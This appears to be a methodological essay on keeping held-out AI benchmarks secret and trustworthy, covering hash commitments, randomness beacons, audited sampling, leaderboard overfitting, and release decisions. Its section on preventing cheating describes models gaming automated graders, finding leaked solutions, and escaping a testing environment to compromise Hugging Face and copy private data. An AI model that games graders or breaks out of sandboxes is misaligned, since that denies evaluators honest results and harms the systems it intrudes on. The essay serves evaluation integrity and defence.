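Existing benchmarks have part of this design. Trashchenkov describes the held-out cases from his public generator and private seed as "auditable in mechanism and private in content". For *MedPhysBench*, a test of medical physics calculations, Nusrat (2026) derived the seeds of 1,200 test items from a secret 32-byte key and published one hash covering the identifiers and parameters of all the items, and others covering their wording and the grader. These measures fix the test's contents, but a commitment to a key can't show that it was the first key its owner tried unless the seeds also depend on a beacon value published after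 the commitment.

*TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of how well models detect conflicts between Chinese laws, derived its seeds from the hash of an earlier registered plan instead of choosing them or using a beacon. It converted the first eight characters of the hash to the number 2,248,653,989 and used that to draw 18 main seeds and 12 backups. Any reviewer can repeat the derivation. However, the hash already existed when the researchers wrote the new plan, so in principle they could have looked at the resulting seeds and adjusted the rule for drawing them. The seeds were also public from the start, so this method would not work for a secret test, though it is fine for repeating an experiment.

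The choice of beacon matters a little. NIST runs its beacon alone, so readers have to trust NIST. A group of organisations runs the drand beacon, and its values are safe unless a set number of those organisations collude. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) rules out the Ethereum blockchain's public random numbers because the participants who act last in each period can bias them.

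Even with a good beacon, the researchers could register ten keys under ten titles, wait for the pulse, run all ten tests and publish only one. They could also run a single test, dislike the result, claim a technical fault and start again. Panossian reports three abandoned attempts to seal his study before the one he used, and Gracia declares each withdrawn list in a later timestamped file. These disclosures are reassuring but depend on the researchers' honesty.

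### Revealing a sample that nobody picked

Outsiders may also want to know whether the 400 hidden instances are any good, and the researchers can't publish them all. The usual compromise is to show a sample, but people who choose their own sample will tend to leave out the embarrassing items. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry to prevent this, building on an audit sketched in *Benchmarking is Broken*. It works as follows:

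1. The data holder hashes each item with its own 32-byte salt. The holder then signs the list of hashes, together with the share of items to reveal and a name for the audit.
2. The holder sends the signed list to several servers with independent operators. The servers never see the items. Each one records the time of arrival.
3. The list names the current round of the drand beacon, which publishes a value every three seconds. The value two rounds later will pick the sample. A server accepts the list only if that value is still more than a second away.
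4. When the value appears, each server combines it with the hash of the signed list to compute the sample, then signs a receipt.
5. The holder reveals the selected items and their salts. Anyone can check them against the receipts, even if the servers no longer exist. If the holder fails to reveal a selected item, the audit fails.

The holder names the round in step 3 because messages don't reach all the servers at the same moment. Without a fixed round, three servers chose different rounds in 30 of 60 trials when the last server received the list 1.5 seconds after the first. With a fixed round, they agreed on all 807 submissions they accepted, but a server must reject a list that arrives too late. Karamuk and colleagues ran these tests on local servers, so they don't know how often delays on the wider internet would cause rejections.

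How much the sample reveals depends on how many items are bad. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are faulty and the beacon picks 100. The chance that it misses all ten is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

and the chance of catching at least one is 0.65. If the holder can secretly make five commitments to the same data, changing only the salts, each gets a different sample. The holder then publishes the best one. The fault comes to light only if all five samples contain a bad item, so the chance of escape is

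1 − 0.653⁵ ≈ 0.88

With 50 bad items, the corresponding figures are 0.0045 and 0.022. Random sampling is good at exposing a widely faulty test but poor at finding a few bad items, and hidden attempts make it much worse at finding those few.

To prevent repeated draws, each server accepts only one commitment under a given name, and the party relying on the audit fixes the name and the list of required servers beforehand. If even one of those servers is honest, the holder can't obtain a full set of receipts for two versions. But the holder sees the beacon's value as soon as everyone else does, and could abandon a bad draw, claim that a server failed to respond and try again under a new name. After the draw, the relying party therefore checks what every required server registered under the agreed name. If any server has a valid commitment under that name, that commitment counts as the audit,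 whether or not the holder likes the sample. An honest holder will also fail the audit if its connection to one server fails.

Karamuk and colleagues also estimate how large a penalty would deter cheating. With one bad item and a 10% sample, a holder who cares only about expected gains will stay honest if the penalty is at least nine times the gain from cheating. With five hidden attempts, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. No plausible penalty for a bad benchmark is that large, so the rule against redraws does more to prevent cheating than any penalty could.

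The rule doesn't stop someone from using a different identity, since new signing keys are easy to create. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark that would limit the number of identities by admitting only invited institutions, with one server each. They have not yet reported measurements from it.

For the network study, a 10% sample would be 40 of the 400 held-out instances. If ten were faulty, the sample would miss all ten about 34% of the time, almost the same as with 1,000 items. But showing even one instance gives away its kind of fault. Before the final evaluation, the researchers should register the list and then use the beacon to choose the sample, but show the sample only to a reviewer bound to secrecy until the evaluation is over.

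### Publishing answers as hashes

Some dual-use tests have questions that are safe to publish but answers that are not. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. Experts write questions with short, exact answers, then hash the answers. An auditor, who never sees the answers, sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough hashes agree. Developers can then put these questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

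Like a hashed password, an answer protected by a hashmark is vulnerable to guessing. The salt in a commitment can stay secret until the end, but everyone who uses a hashmark needs the salt to check an answer. *Hashmarks* uses the question itself as the salt. This stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for all the questions, but they can still guess the answer to each one, which takes at most two tries for a yes-or-no question.

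The experts can slow the guessing down with a deliberately slow hash function, which might take a minute per answer on one processor core. If the answer is one of 20 devices in a toy network, an attacker still finds it within 20 minutes. A list of 10,000 candidates takes about a week, or under two hours with 100 cores. A language model can shorten the search further by ranking the candidates, even if its first guess is rarely right.

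The answers therefore have to be obscure, but they must also match to the last character, since a stray space produces a different hash. Requiring an exact match rules out most questions about how to do something. It also rules out the network study, where many different repairs are correct and a script has to test each one. Hashing the answers also can't make a developer report its score honestly. *Hashmarks* concedes that it strikes "an imperfect balance" between letting people verify knowledge and keeping them from acquiring it.

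### A faulty test with a perfect hash

A commitment also preserves any errors in the withheld material. Before freezing *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat checked its answers on 60,000 items with a second program, and the two programs agreed almost to the last decimal place. After the models had run, he compared the items with the official report on radiation shielding that they were meant to follow, and found two points that the items misstated or left open. The two programs had agreed because both followed the same specification. Of the nine calculations that the grader had marked wrong across the four best models, four had followed the official report on these points.

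Nusrat kept the frozen grading and reported how much the two points changed. This was the right order, because the hash is there to expose corrections made after the scores are known. But the hash shows only that the test is the one he froze. Someone still had to read the source document to find out whether the test in *MedPhysBench* was valid.

A commitment also covers only the generators that the researchers include in it. If they wrote six held-out generators and committed to the four that suited A, every check would pass. NoCherry samples fairly from the committed items but, as Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge, can't show that the holder left nothing out. The researchers could use the same beacon to draw the four at random from the 12, as section 3 advised. They would first commit to all 12 so that outsiders could confirm the draw, but they would have to keep all 12 secret until the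 draw. Outsiders still couldn't detect any generators that the researchers discarded before committing.

A commitment also can't show that nobody else has seen the material, because copying the material doesn't change its hash. The researchers could have emailed a generator to A's developer the day before committing to it, and a provider that logged the test prompts still has those instances even if the researchers sealed their own copy.

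### Outside evaluators and secure hardware

An outside evaluator can deal with some of this by reading the material. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an occasional exam for language models with public rules, sealed tasks and one central evaluator. Developers freeze their models before any task becomes known, and the organisers publish the tasks and scoring software afterwards. An evaluator with access to the tasks can find faulty items before the exam, which a hash cannot reveal, and can run all the models under the same conditions. But everyone has to trust the evaluator not to leak the tasks, favour a developer or make mistakes, and few organisations have NIST's standing for that role.

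Secure hardware reduces how much people have to trust the evaluator. It is a protected part of a processor that runs a program on data the processor's owner cannot inspect, and signs a statement identifying the program. TRUCE, the private benchmarking proposal from section 1, uses it to keep the test data private while a model runs. TRUCE's alternative is multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. With either method, a provider could run its model on the 400 instances without being able to log them, which would prevent the leak that occurs on the first run over the internet.

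The provider has to cooperate by loading its model into the hardware, and readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the evaluator. The hardware can't assess the test's quality, so someone still has to inspect a sample. According to Karamuk and colleagues, TRUCE lets an auditor choose which committed items to open, but the auditor makes the random choice, so third parties can't confirm that it was fair. Using a randomness beacon to select the items would let them check.

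Evaluators may also need to know whether the provider ran the right model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* considers an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and then serves customers with another. The company can prevent suspicion by publishing a commitment to its model and proving that each answer comes from it, without revealing the model. Such proofs still take far more computation than hashing a file. If the company sees the audit data before committing, it can fit its model to them. Researchers who test a commercial model over the internet usually get no commitment, only the version name that the provider reports.

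For toy networks, the secret is not valuable enough to justify secure hardware. The researchers can commit to the archive, use a beacon to complete the seed, and ask the outsider who reads the sealed plan to inspect the four generators as well. The outsider should also keep a copy of the archive and the salt, so that the commitment can still be opened if the researchers lose the salt or are unwilling to open it after seeing the scores.

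## Running the final evaluation

An evaluation is final if the researchers have frozen the models, prompts, scorer and analysis, have fixed the number of runs, and don't use any score to guide development. Keeping the test secret is not enough, because a developer who scores a model on four hidden generators every Friday and adjusts it every Monday is using them for development, even if nobody outside the research team ever sees an instance.

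This also applies to the researchers. If they reword the prompt because model B misread it on the held-out instances, those 400 instances become development data, and the next score on them is not a final result.

### From frozen models to locked results

Once the researchers have registered the plan, committed to the archive and named the beacon pulse, the run itself has seven steps:

1. Fix the two models. The researchers hash the weight files of any model they run themselves. For a hosted model they can only record the dated identifier, so they also run 20 public instances at the start, middle and end. A sharp change in the answers suggests that the provider has altered something, though 20 instances won't reveal a small change.
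2. Rehearse everything on public instances, from the first prompt to the finished results table, and then freeze the software.
3. After the pulse, build the 400 held-out instances on a machine with no network connection and save the manifest.
4. Shuffle the instances. Complete all six runs on one instance (two models, three prompts) in random order before moving to the next, so that a bad day at a provider doesn't fall on one prompt or one kind of fault.
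5. Save every answer and transcript without scoring it. When the last run ends, hash the whole collection and timestamp the hash.
6. Score the saved answers with the frozen script, review the transcripts with the model names removed, apply the plan's rules, and only then add up the totals.
7. Lodge the complete results with the registry, under embargo where they quote held-out instances. The final evaluation is now over.

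If someone later has to correct the scorer, readers can use the hash from step 5 to check that the answers are still the original ones.

### How repeated scores mislead

Section 1 showed that the best of 20 scores is too high by luck. A developer can inflate the score much more by combining submissions. Suppose a simpler test has 400 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a configuration contains a fault. A developer who knows nothing about networks submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees the score for each. The best sheet will score about 56%. But the developer can keep the 50 or so sheets that scored at least half and answer each question by majority vote among them. These sheets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The combined sheet scores about 61% on the 400 questions but 50% on any new ones. With 400 random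 sheets instead of 100, it would score about 71% on the original questions.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used this "boosting attack" to test leaderboards. They showed that the false gain grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test items. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 5 percentage points for 400 items.

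### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's own mechanism, the Ladder, reports less. If a new score exceeds the last reported one by more than a fixed step, η, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the last reported score. With a step of 5 points, usually only one or two of the 100 random sheets after the first would change the reported score, so the developer would have almost nothing to combine.

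*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a *reusable holdout*, which also uses a second dataset that the developer can see. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the scores on the visible and hidden data. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the visible score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The threshold is also noisy, so that a developer can't find the hidden score by testing scores near it.

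The table shows what each mechanism would report for five versions of model A, with a 5-point step for the Ladder and a 4-point threshold for the reusable holdout. It leaves out the noise.

| Version | Public score | Held-out score | Ladder reports | Reusable holdout reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 50 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 50 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 49.0 | 50 | 49.0, and deducts one |
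| 4 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 50 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 55 | 59.0 |

The Ladder tracks only the best version so far, so the developer never learns that version 3 was worse than an earlier version. The reusable holdout shows that version 3 had overfitted to the public instances.

Both come with guarantees. For the Ladder, after *t* submissions, the probability that the reported score is more than ε + η away from the true score of the best version is at most

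exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) ln(4*t*/η) + 1)

The developer may choose each submission in any way, but the test items must be independent draws from one distribution. If each team has its own Ladder, nobody may hold more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Every answer from the reusable holdout is, with high probability, close to the true value until the developer has overfitted to the visible data a set number of times. The developer can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the hidden set. The hidden items must again be independent draws, but the visible data can come from anywhere.

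On a test of 400 instances, these guarantees are too loose to be of much use. With 20 submissions and the best choice of step, the Ladder's formula ensures only that the reported score is within about 42 points of the true score at 95% confidence. Getting within 5 points would take about 240,000 instances. The explicit bound for the reusable holdout is worse, requiring over a million instances to get within 10 points on 20 questions, even with a budget of one.

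In practice the mechanisms do far better than their proofs guarantee. Dwork and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 examples whose labels were pure noise and checked it against 10,000 held-out ones. An ordinary holdout gave an accuracy above 63% when the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate, even with less noise than the proof requires. Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step in their leaderboard, the Ladder, with a rough significance test, and it stayed accurate under a boosting attack on 4,000 labels. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm but not that it was needed.

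The assumption about independent draws matters more to the network study than the constants do. The 400 instances are a fair sample of what four generators produce, but not of network faults in general. Either mechanism could stop a developer from fitting the particular instances, but the developer could still gradually get better at only those four kinds of fault. The reusable holdout has a further problem if the held-out faults are simply harder than the public ones, because the two scores would then differ every time and soon use up the budget.

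A single final evaluation needs neither mechanism. Both are useful for a standing leaderboard, or for a hidden practice set that developers may consult before the final run.

### Does this apply to a few large releases?

The theory about thousands of submissions is about the number of scores, not releases, so it can apply even to developers that release large models only a few times a year. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified the 27 private versions of Llama 4 mentioned in section 1. They recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and cap the number of private versions a company can test at once, for example at three. Some of them had submitted their own models to the ranking, so they had a stake in its rules, but the case for counting hidden submissions doesn't depend on that.

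If only a few scores have been released, another result from Dwork and colleagues gives a rough limit on how much they can distort the final evaluation. When all the earlier feedback fits into *b* bits, it can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2^*b*. An exact score out of 400 takes about 8.6 bits. With no earlier feedback, a standard bound puts a model's measured score within 7 points of its true score at 95% confidence. After three exact scores, the limit widens to 16 points. If the researchers had only said whether each earlier model passed 50%, the limit would be 8.5 points. The two wider limits are worst cases, and a developer would reach them only by using all the information in each score.

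Ordinary developers don't seem to do this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarises the evidence. When researchers collected fresh test data for image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy shifted but the models' relative progress mostly held up, and a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

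Allouah and Duchi doubt that this is enough when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a model can then be the best in many different ways, and each new "best" reveals information. At a fixed accuracy, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √*k* for *k* submissions. They attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, using the feedback to build a final entry each time. When the feedback covered separate tasks, this entry ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in an average of 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback covered only the overall score. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any developer makes by releasing models, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

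Publishing a separate score for each of the network study's four held-out generators is safe after one final evaluation, but doing so for every new version of model A would be a mistake.

### What the provider of a hosted model sees

Testing a hosted model can reveal the test itself to the developer, as well as the scores. Some organizers of machine-learning competitions take the strictest view and count any test data sent to a hosted model as leaked. They therefore argue that evaluators should put robustness ahead of the ability to repeat a static test, and should prefer fresh tasks that all entrants attempt at about the same time.

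This may be too harsh as a description of what providers do, since many may never train on what they receive, but it is a sound rule for planning because outsiders can't check. It does prevent later researchers from using the old items for a clean comparison. If model C appears next year and attempts 400 new instances, the standard error of its lead over model A's old score is about 3.5 points, compared with about 2.2 if C attempted the same instances as A. Giving C more new instances can't close that gap, because A's old score alone has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If A is still available, the researchers can run both models on the new instances and lose no precision, so the old items are irreplaceable only for comparisons with a model that its provider has withdrawn.

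The researchers should also archive the original items for checking old results, and use new ones for testing new models. Someone who doubts the published result for A will want to run the same version of A on the same items, and a leak can't affect the answers of a model that hasn't changed.

Before the run, the researchers should ask each provider in writing whether it trains on customers' inputs, how long it stores them, who can read them and what exceptions apply. A provider that promises not to train on inputs may still store them. It may also keep prompts for longer if a safety filter flags them, which is more likely with a dual-use test than with most others. If a cloud company resells access to the model, its terms matter too. The researchers should save a dated copy of all these terms with the results, since a provider can change them.

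Researchers can avoid sending anything to a provider by downloading a model's weights and running them on machines with no outside connection. This works only if the developer releases the weights or agrees to supply them. The researchers must also set up the model correctly, because a faulty installation can lower its score. They can check the installation by first running the local copy on a public benchmark and comparing its score with the developer's published result.

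### Keeping the model away from the answers

A model with tools can also cheat during the run. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found two types of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

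CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends limiting internet access according to the task. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline and allows its cybersecurity evaluations to install software and visit a few approved sites. The network study's plan already rules out internet access. The researchers must also switch off any search tool that runs on a hosted model's servers, because blocking internet access on their own machines won't disable it.

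The answers, the seed, the generator's code and the scoring script should be on a separate machine from the model. When the model has finished, the researchers copy out its repaired configuration and check it in a clean environment, so that nothing else the model changed can influence the result. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. That incident is reason enough not to rely on a single barrier between a model and its scorer.

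A faulty check can pass a wrong solution even when the evaluation is isolated. A model could "repair" a blocked connection by deleting every filter rule, and a script that tests only whether traffic gets through would pass it. The script should also test that forbidden traffic stays blocked, and the prompt should say that the repair must preserve the other rules. CAISI found that its own prompts left out some restrictions and made others too broad. One prompt forbade models to look up any further information about a software flaw, although CAISI considered downloading the source code reasonable.

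Someone then has to review the transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI, with too many transcripts to read by hand, gave language models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what counted and what didn't. CAISI started with model reviewers that flagged too much, checked their findings by hand and refined the rules. Combining several reviewers reduced stray errors. The reviewers also did better when they were given the intended solution and told whether the model had succeeded. In the network study, they should therefore see the result of each run, but they should not see which model produced it.

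This method creates a new leak if the reviewer is a hosted model, because its provider would receive the held-out instances and their solutions. The researchers should use a local model and have people check whatever it flags.

When rule-breaking is rare, CAISI suggests finding the affected runs and discarding them. When it is common, the scoring can mark them as failures. The plan in section 4 should count them as failures either way, since discarding a run leaves the other model's result on that instance without a comparison.

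Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find cheating that the researchers missed. The coding benchmark SWE-bench hosts logs of its leaderboard entries, so when people discovered that models could find solutions in a project's version history, they could check which results were affected. CAISI points out that sharing a representative subset of transcripts has similar benefits and still protects a held-out set. The network study's researchers can publish all the transcripts from their rehearsal on the public generators. These show how they ran the models, but not how the models behaved on the held-out faults. The transcripts from the held-out faults have to wait for the decision on releasing the withheld generators.

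### When something goes wrong

Suppose the researchers find, after adding up the scores, that the scoring script rejects a valid way of writing an address range. They can repair the script, whichever model gains, if the task description shows that the script was wrong and the stored answers are enough to correct the scores. They must then re-score every answer from both models and publish both the original and corrected scores. If the two sets of scores lead to different conclusions about models A and B, the researchers should claim neither conclusion until both models have attempted new instances.

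How researchers look for bugs in the scoring script matters as much as how they fix them. Suppose models A and B each repair 200 instances correctly, but the script wrongly rejects ten of each model's repairs. Researchers who expected A to win might examine only A's failures, restore its score to 200, leave B's at 190 and report a 2.5-point lead that doesn't exist. The outside reviewer should check equal-sized random samples of both models' results, including passes as well as failures, with the model names removed.

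Re-scoring can't help if a fault, such as a broken tool or a missing file, affected what the models saw. The researchers then have to fix that fault, change nothing else, and run both models again on instances from a new key and a new pulse. A prompt that worked as registered doesn't count as a fault just because one model did badly with it, so they should not rewrite it for that reason. They should also publish the first results.

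An interruption is easier to deal with if nobody has seen a score. If a provider's service fails after 1,500 of the 2,400 runs, the order in step 4 leaves 250 instances with all six runs complete. The researchers can finish the remaining runs with the same settings when the service returns. If the provider has meanwhile replaced the model, they should stop and report the results for those 250 instances. The 250 are a random sample of the 400, so the comparison is still fair, but the standard error of A's lead rises from about 2.2 points to 2.8.

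A new model, C, may also come out during the study. Before the first held-out run, the researchers can add it through a public amendment to the plan. After that run, it can't join the final evaluation, but they can test it on the same 400 instances as a separate, exploratory comparison if its developer has had no access to them. If C comes from the company that hosts A, the researchers should assume the company has the instances. This also applies to the later models suggested for testing in section 4.

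For the reason given in section 3, a new seed is enough for a claim about new instances of those four kinds of fault, but a claim about kinds that nobody has practised needs fresh held-out generators. A new final evaluation also needs fresh generators if the researchers have used held-out results to improve a prompt or a model, or if a generator's code or description has leaked. Writing a generator can take weeks, so it helps to prepare a few spares at the start, commit to them with the others and leave them unused until one of these things happens.

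## Deciding when to release the held-out generators, and to whom

As section 1 explained, keeping a held-out generator secret no longer protects a result once the final evaluation is over. Secrecy may still keep the test usable for later models or keep hazardous material from intruders, so the researchers should release the generator only if neither reason still applies. They can remove the first reason themselves by no longer using the generator for testing, but whether the second still applies depends largely on other people.

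### The case for opening the material

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list ten practices that stop others from reproducing or auditing research in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*. One is *dataset hiding*, not disclosing the sources of a model's training data. Another is *closed evaluation*, the use of test data that outsiders can't see. They accept that a team may have a good reason to hide training data, such as privacy, but object that hidden data makes worse practices possible because nobody can check. The network study is a closed evaluation while its researchers keep the four generators secret.

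Honest researchers also make mistakes they may never notice. Leech and colleagues cite error rates of more than 9% for MMLU, the general-knowledge test from section 3, and 57% for its virology questions. Anyone could check those questions because they were public, but a secret virology test with as many errors might stay in use for years.

A published design doesn't replace the files. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) tested whether coding agents could tell which of their earlier findings about a program still held after it changed. It used artificially generated programs, and the agents found shortcuts in the files. In one early round, 19 of 24 sessions looked up the previous version in the version history. In another case, an agent used the files' dates to see which had changed. Hsu and colleagues found and reported these leaks, but a reader with only the design could not have discovered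 them.

Withholding can also leave a result unexplained. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often eight models gave unsafe answers when testers disguised harmful requests with known tricks. Three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests. These models may have been robust, misunderstood the requests or reacted to the disguise itself, or the automated judge may have made mistakes. Readers can't test these explanations because the requests, answers and judge's settings are all restricted.

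Waiting to release the generators can also limit what outsiders are able to check. If a provider withdraws model A before the researchers release the generators, an outsider can still rebuild the instances and rescore the stored answers, but can no longer run the model.

### The case for withholding it

Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train on published prompts and tune their models to satisfy a published judge, so scores can rise without any improvement in safety. The same prompts also save attackers work. All eight models they tested have public weights, and a developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

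This disagreement is narrower than it looks. Leech and colleagues list private benchmarks among the defences against contamination, while Maple and colleagues reserve the full evidence for authorised auditors but say that a developer's own word is not enough. The remaining dispute is whether a few approved auditors can replace everyone else who might have checked the evidence.

Researchers can release a withheld generator later, but they can't undo a release. Deleting the file from their website doesn't remove copies that others have downloaded, archived or added to a training set, and a developer can't easily make a trained model forget it. This favours waiting while the hazard is unclear and someone is working to clarify it, but it doesn't justify withholding a generator just because nobody has reviewed it.

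Withholding the generators doesn't guarantee that they stay secret. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) note in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* that OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset during the Hugging Face incident.

### A procedure for each generator

Because each held-out generator has its own commitment, the researchers can decide on them one at a time:

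1. Check that the results are locked. The complete results are with the registry, the outside reviewer has opened the commitment and rebuilt the instances, and no dispute about the scoring is open.
2. Ask whether anyone will test a later model with this generator. If so, wait until that test is over, or replace the generator with one of the spares from section 6.
3. Have people outside the team review the hazard.
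4. Review the models' answers, the transcripts and the scoring script separately from the generator's code.
5. For each piece, choose public release, managed access, release at a later date, or continued withholding with a date for the next review.

In step 2, the researchers gain little by waiting if they expect to test only the successors of A and B, because the providers may already have the instances.

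In step 3, the researchers could be biased toward publishing, which brings them citations, or toward withholding, which spares them the embarrassment of an outsider finding a mistake. Maple and colleagues sent their preliminary results and proposed disclosure rules to working group members and external experts before publishing. They judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, whether the material has a lawful use, whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials, and how skilled the likely attackers are. For a network fault, reviewers should also ask how many owners have repaired it and what the generator adds to tools that anyone can already download.

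Outside advice can favour more disclosure. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that publishing individual models' scores on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to such exploitation. The team expects to publish these scores in future, but withheld them because it couldn't yet give adequate margins of error.

Step 4 is separate because a model's answer can be more dangerous than the question. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) put 480 requests about risky biomedical work to five models and graded each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a complete procedure). Under their policy, answers at levels 0 and 1 can generally be public after routine screening, level 2 answers may need redaction, and complete level 3 answers stay out of the open release. Their reported rates imply that about 1,530 of the 2,400 answers are at levels 0 and 1, 810 at level 2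 and fewer than 60 at level 3. Withholding every answer because of the few at level 3 would have been a loss to readers that far outweighed the added protection.

Zhu and colleagues also allow releasing the grades without the text. Readers can then recompute the averages, but they can't check whether the grades are correct. In a sample of 250 answers that people also graded, about 15% of those that the program put at level 2 or above should have been graded lower.

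The network study's scoring script also needs to be divided. The formula for the overall score should already be public, but the checks for a misordered filter rule reveal the fault, so they should stay with the generator. Maple and colleagues similarly publish their automated judge's stages, grading rules and measured error rates, but keep its prompts, component models and thresholds for authorised reviewers.

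### One harmless generator and one that isn't

One of the four held-out generators gives two toy machines the same address. Another puts filter rules in the wrong order. Suppose the researchers took its 30 patterns from the firewalls of three hospitals that agreed to help. A programmer could convert that generator's output to the format of a common firewall in a few days.

| Question | Duplicate address | Misordered filter rules |
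|---|---|---|
| Are the results locked? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a later test planned? | Yes, but a spare generator is ready | No |
| What do outside reviewers say about the hazard? | Negligible, since any textbook describes the fault | Two hospitals still have unrepaired rules, and other hospitals may have the same ones |
| What happens to answers and transcripts? | Public | Public pass or fail for each instance, with the text restricted |
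| What happens to the scoring script? | Public | Public formula, restricted checks |
| Decision | Public release now | Managed access, with another review in 12 months or when the hospitals finish their repairs, if that is sooner |

If no spare were ready for the duplicate-address generator, the researchers would have to wait for the later test before releasing it, but they could still announce a firm date because they control when that test takes place. A firm date would be a mistake for the filter-rule generator, since the hospitals might not have finished by then. Waiting only for the hospitals would also be a mistake, because one of them might never reply. The 12-month review requires someone to reconsider the release even if nothing has happened.

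The researchers could also immediately publish a weaker version of the filter-rule generator, with ten textbook patterns instead of the 30 from the hospitals. Another team could then see how the generator works and replicate the study with its own patterns. Nobody could use the weaker version to reproduce the original result, because it would not rebuild the original 100 instances.

### What other teams have released

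Published policies range from almost completely open to tightly restricted. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is at the open end. It tests programs that detect malicious "skills", which are installable packages of instructions for AI agents. The table compares this team's policy with those of the four teams already mentioned.

| Team | Public | Restricted | How to get access |
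|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Text of all 9,740 skills, exact for 9,735 of them, with labels and hashes | Exact text of five skills, and some full packages | Packages from the original sources, on their terms |
| Hsu and colleagues | Generator design, test procedure, analysis code | Generated programs, hidden tests, answers | Justified request to the corresponding author |
| Zhu and colleagues | Redacted prompts, grading rules and code, overall results | Full high-risk prompts, the most dangerous answers | Request stating purpose, intended use, data handling and affiliation |
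| Heldt and colleagues | Anonymised outcomes, analysis scripts, hashes | Software, attack instructions, repairs, agents' logs | Request, subject to safeguards and coordinated disclosure |
| Maple and colleagues | Overall grades, pooled results, grading rules, error rates | Attack prompts, code, judge's settings, detailed results for each model | Authorisation as an auditor or trusted researcher |

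Wang and colleagues could release nearly everything because they drew on 13 public sources. They withheld the exact text of five skills that contained sensitive credentials and published cleaned versions instead. But 186 of the texts came from researchers' own archived copies, because the public releases of two sources had included only descriptions and labels. The argument that attackers could already get the material is weaker for those texts, though many had probably appeared on public marketplaces.

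Nothing in the programs that Hsu and colleagues generated appears dangerous, so contamination is the only reason to restrict them. Every program has newly invented names, and a new seed produces another program. The researchers could arguably have published the seven sets of files they used and withheld new sets for later tests, but the results of those tests would not be exactly comparable with the original 42 sessions.

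Heldt and colleagues tested models on software with unpatched flaws that they had reported privately. They are withholding the material until coordinated disclosure, when researchers and the people responsible for the software agree to make the flaws public. Until then, their tables give only a letter code for each software environment and a group number for the type of weakness. Once users have installed a fix, the flaw is less useful to an attacker, so the material is safer to release. But publishing the flaw and its fix also lets models learn them, so the material is no longer a good test of unseen flaws.

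Maple and colleagues treat the scores as sensitive, because an attacker could use a detailed table to find the weakest model. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect to publish nothing more detailed than results pooled across all the models. The network study has a mild version of this problem. If model A repairs 90% of the hospital patterns and model B repairs 20%, an intruder learns which one to use.

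### What happened to the biology and chemistry tests

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that several parts of LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical biology research, were very hard when it appeared, but that models have since come close to full marks or beaten human experts on some of them. Others have also improved on the test; OpenAI, for example, turned its multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols into open-ended ones.

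Laurent and colleagues attribute the higher scores to more capable models and better agents. Exposure to the published questions could also have contributed, and a secret set of comparable questions would help separate the two explanations. Models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version of the benchmark, but this drop doesn't measure contamination because most of the questions have a harder format, such as requiring a written answer instead of a choice from a list.

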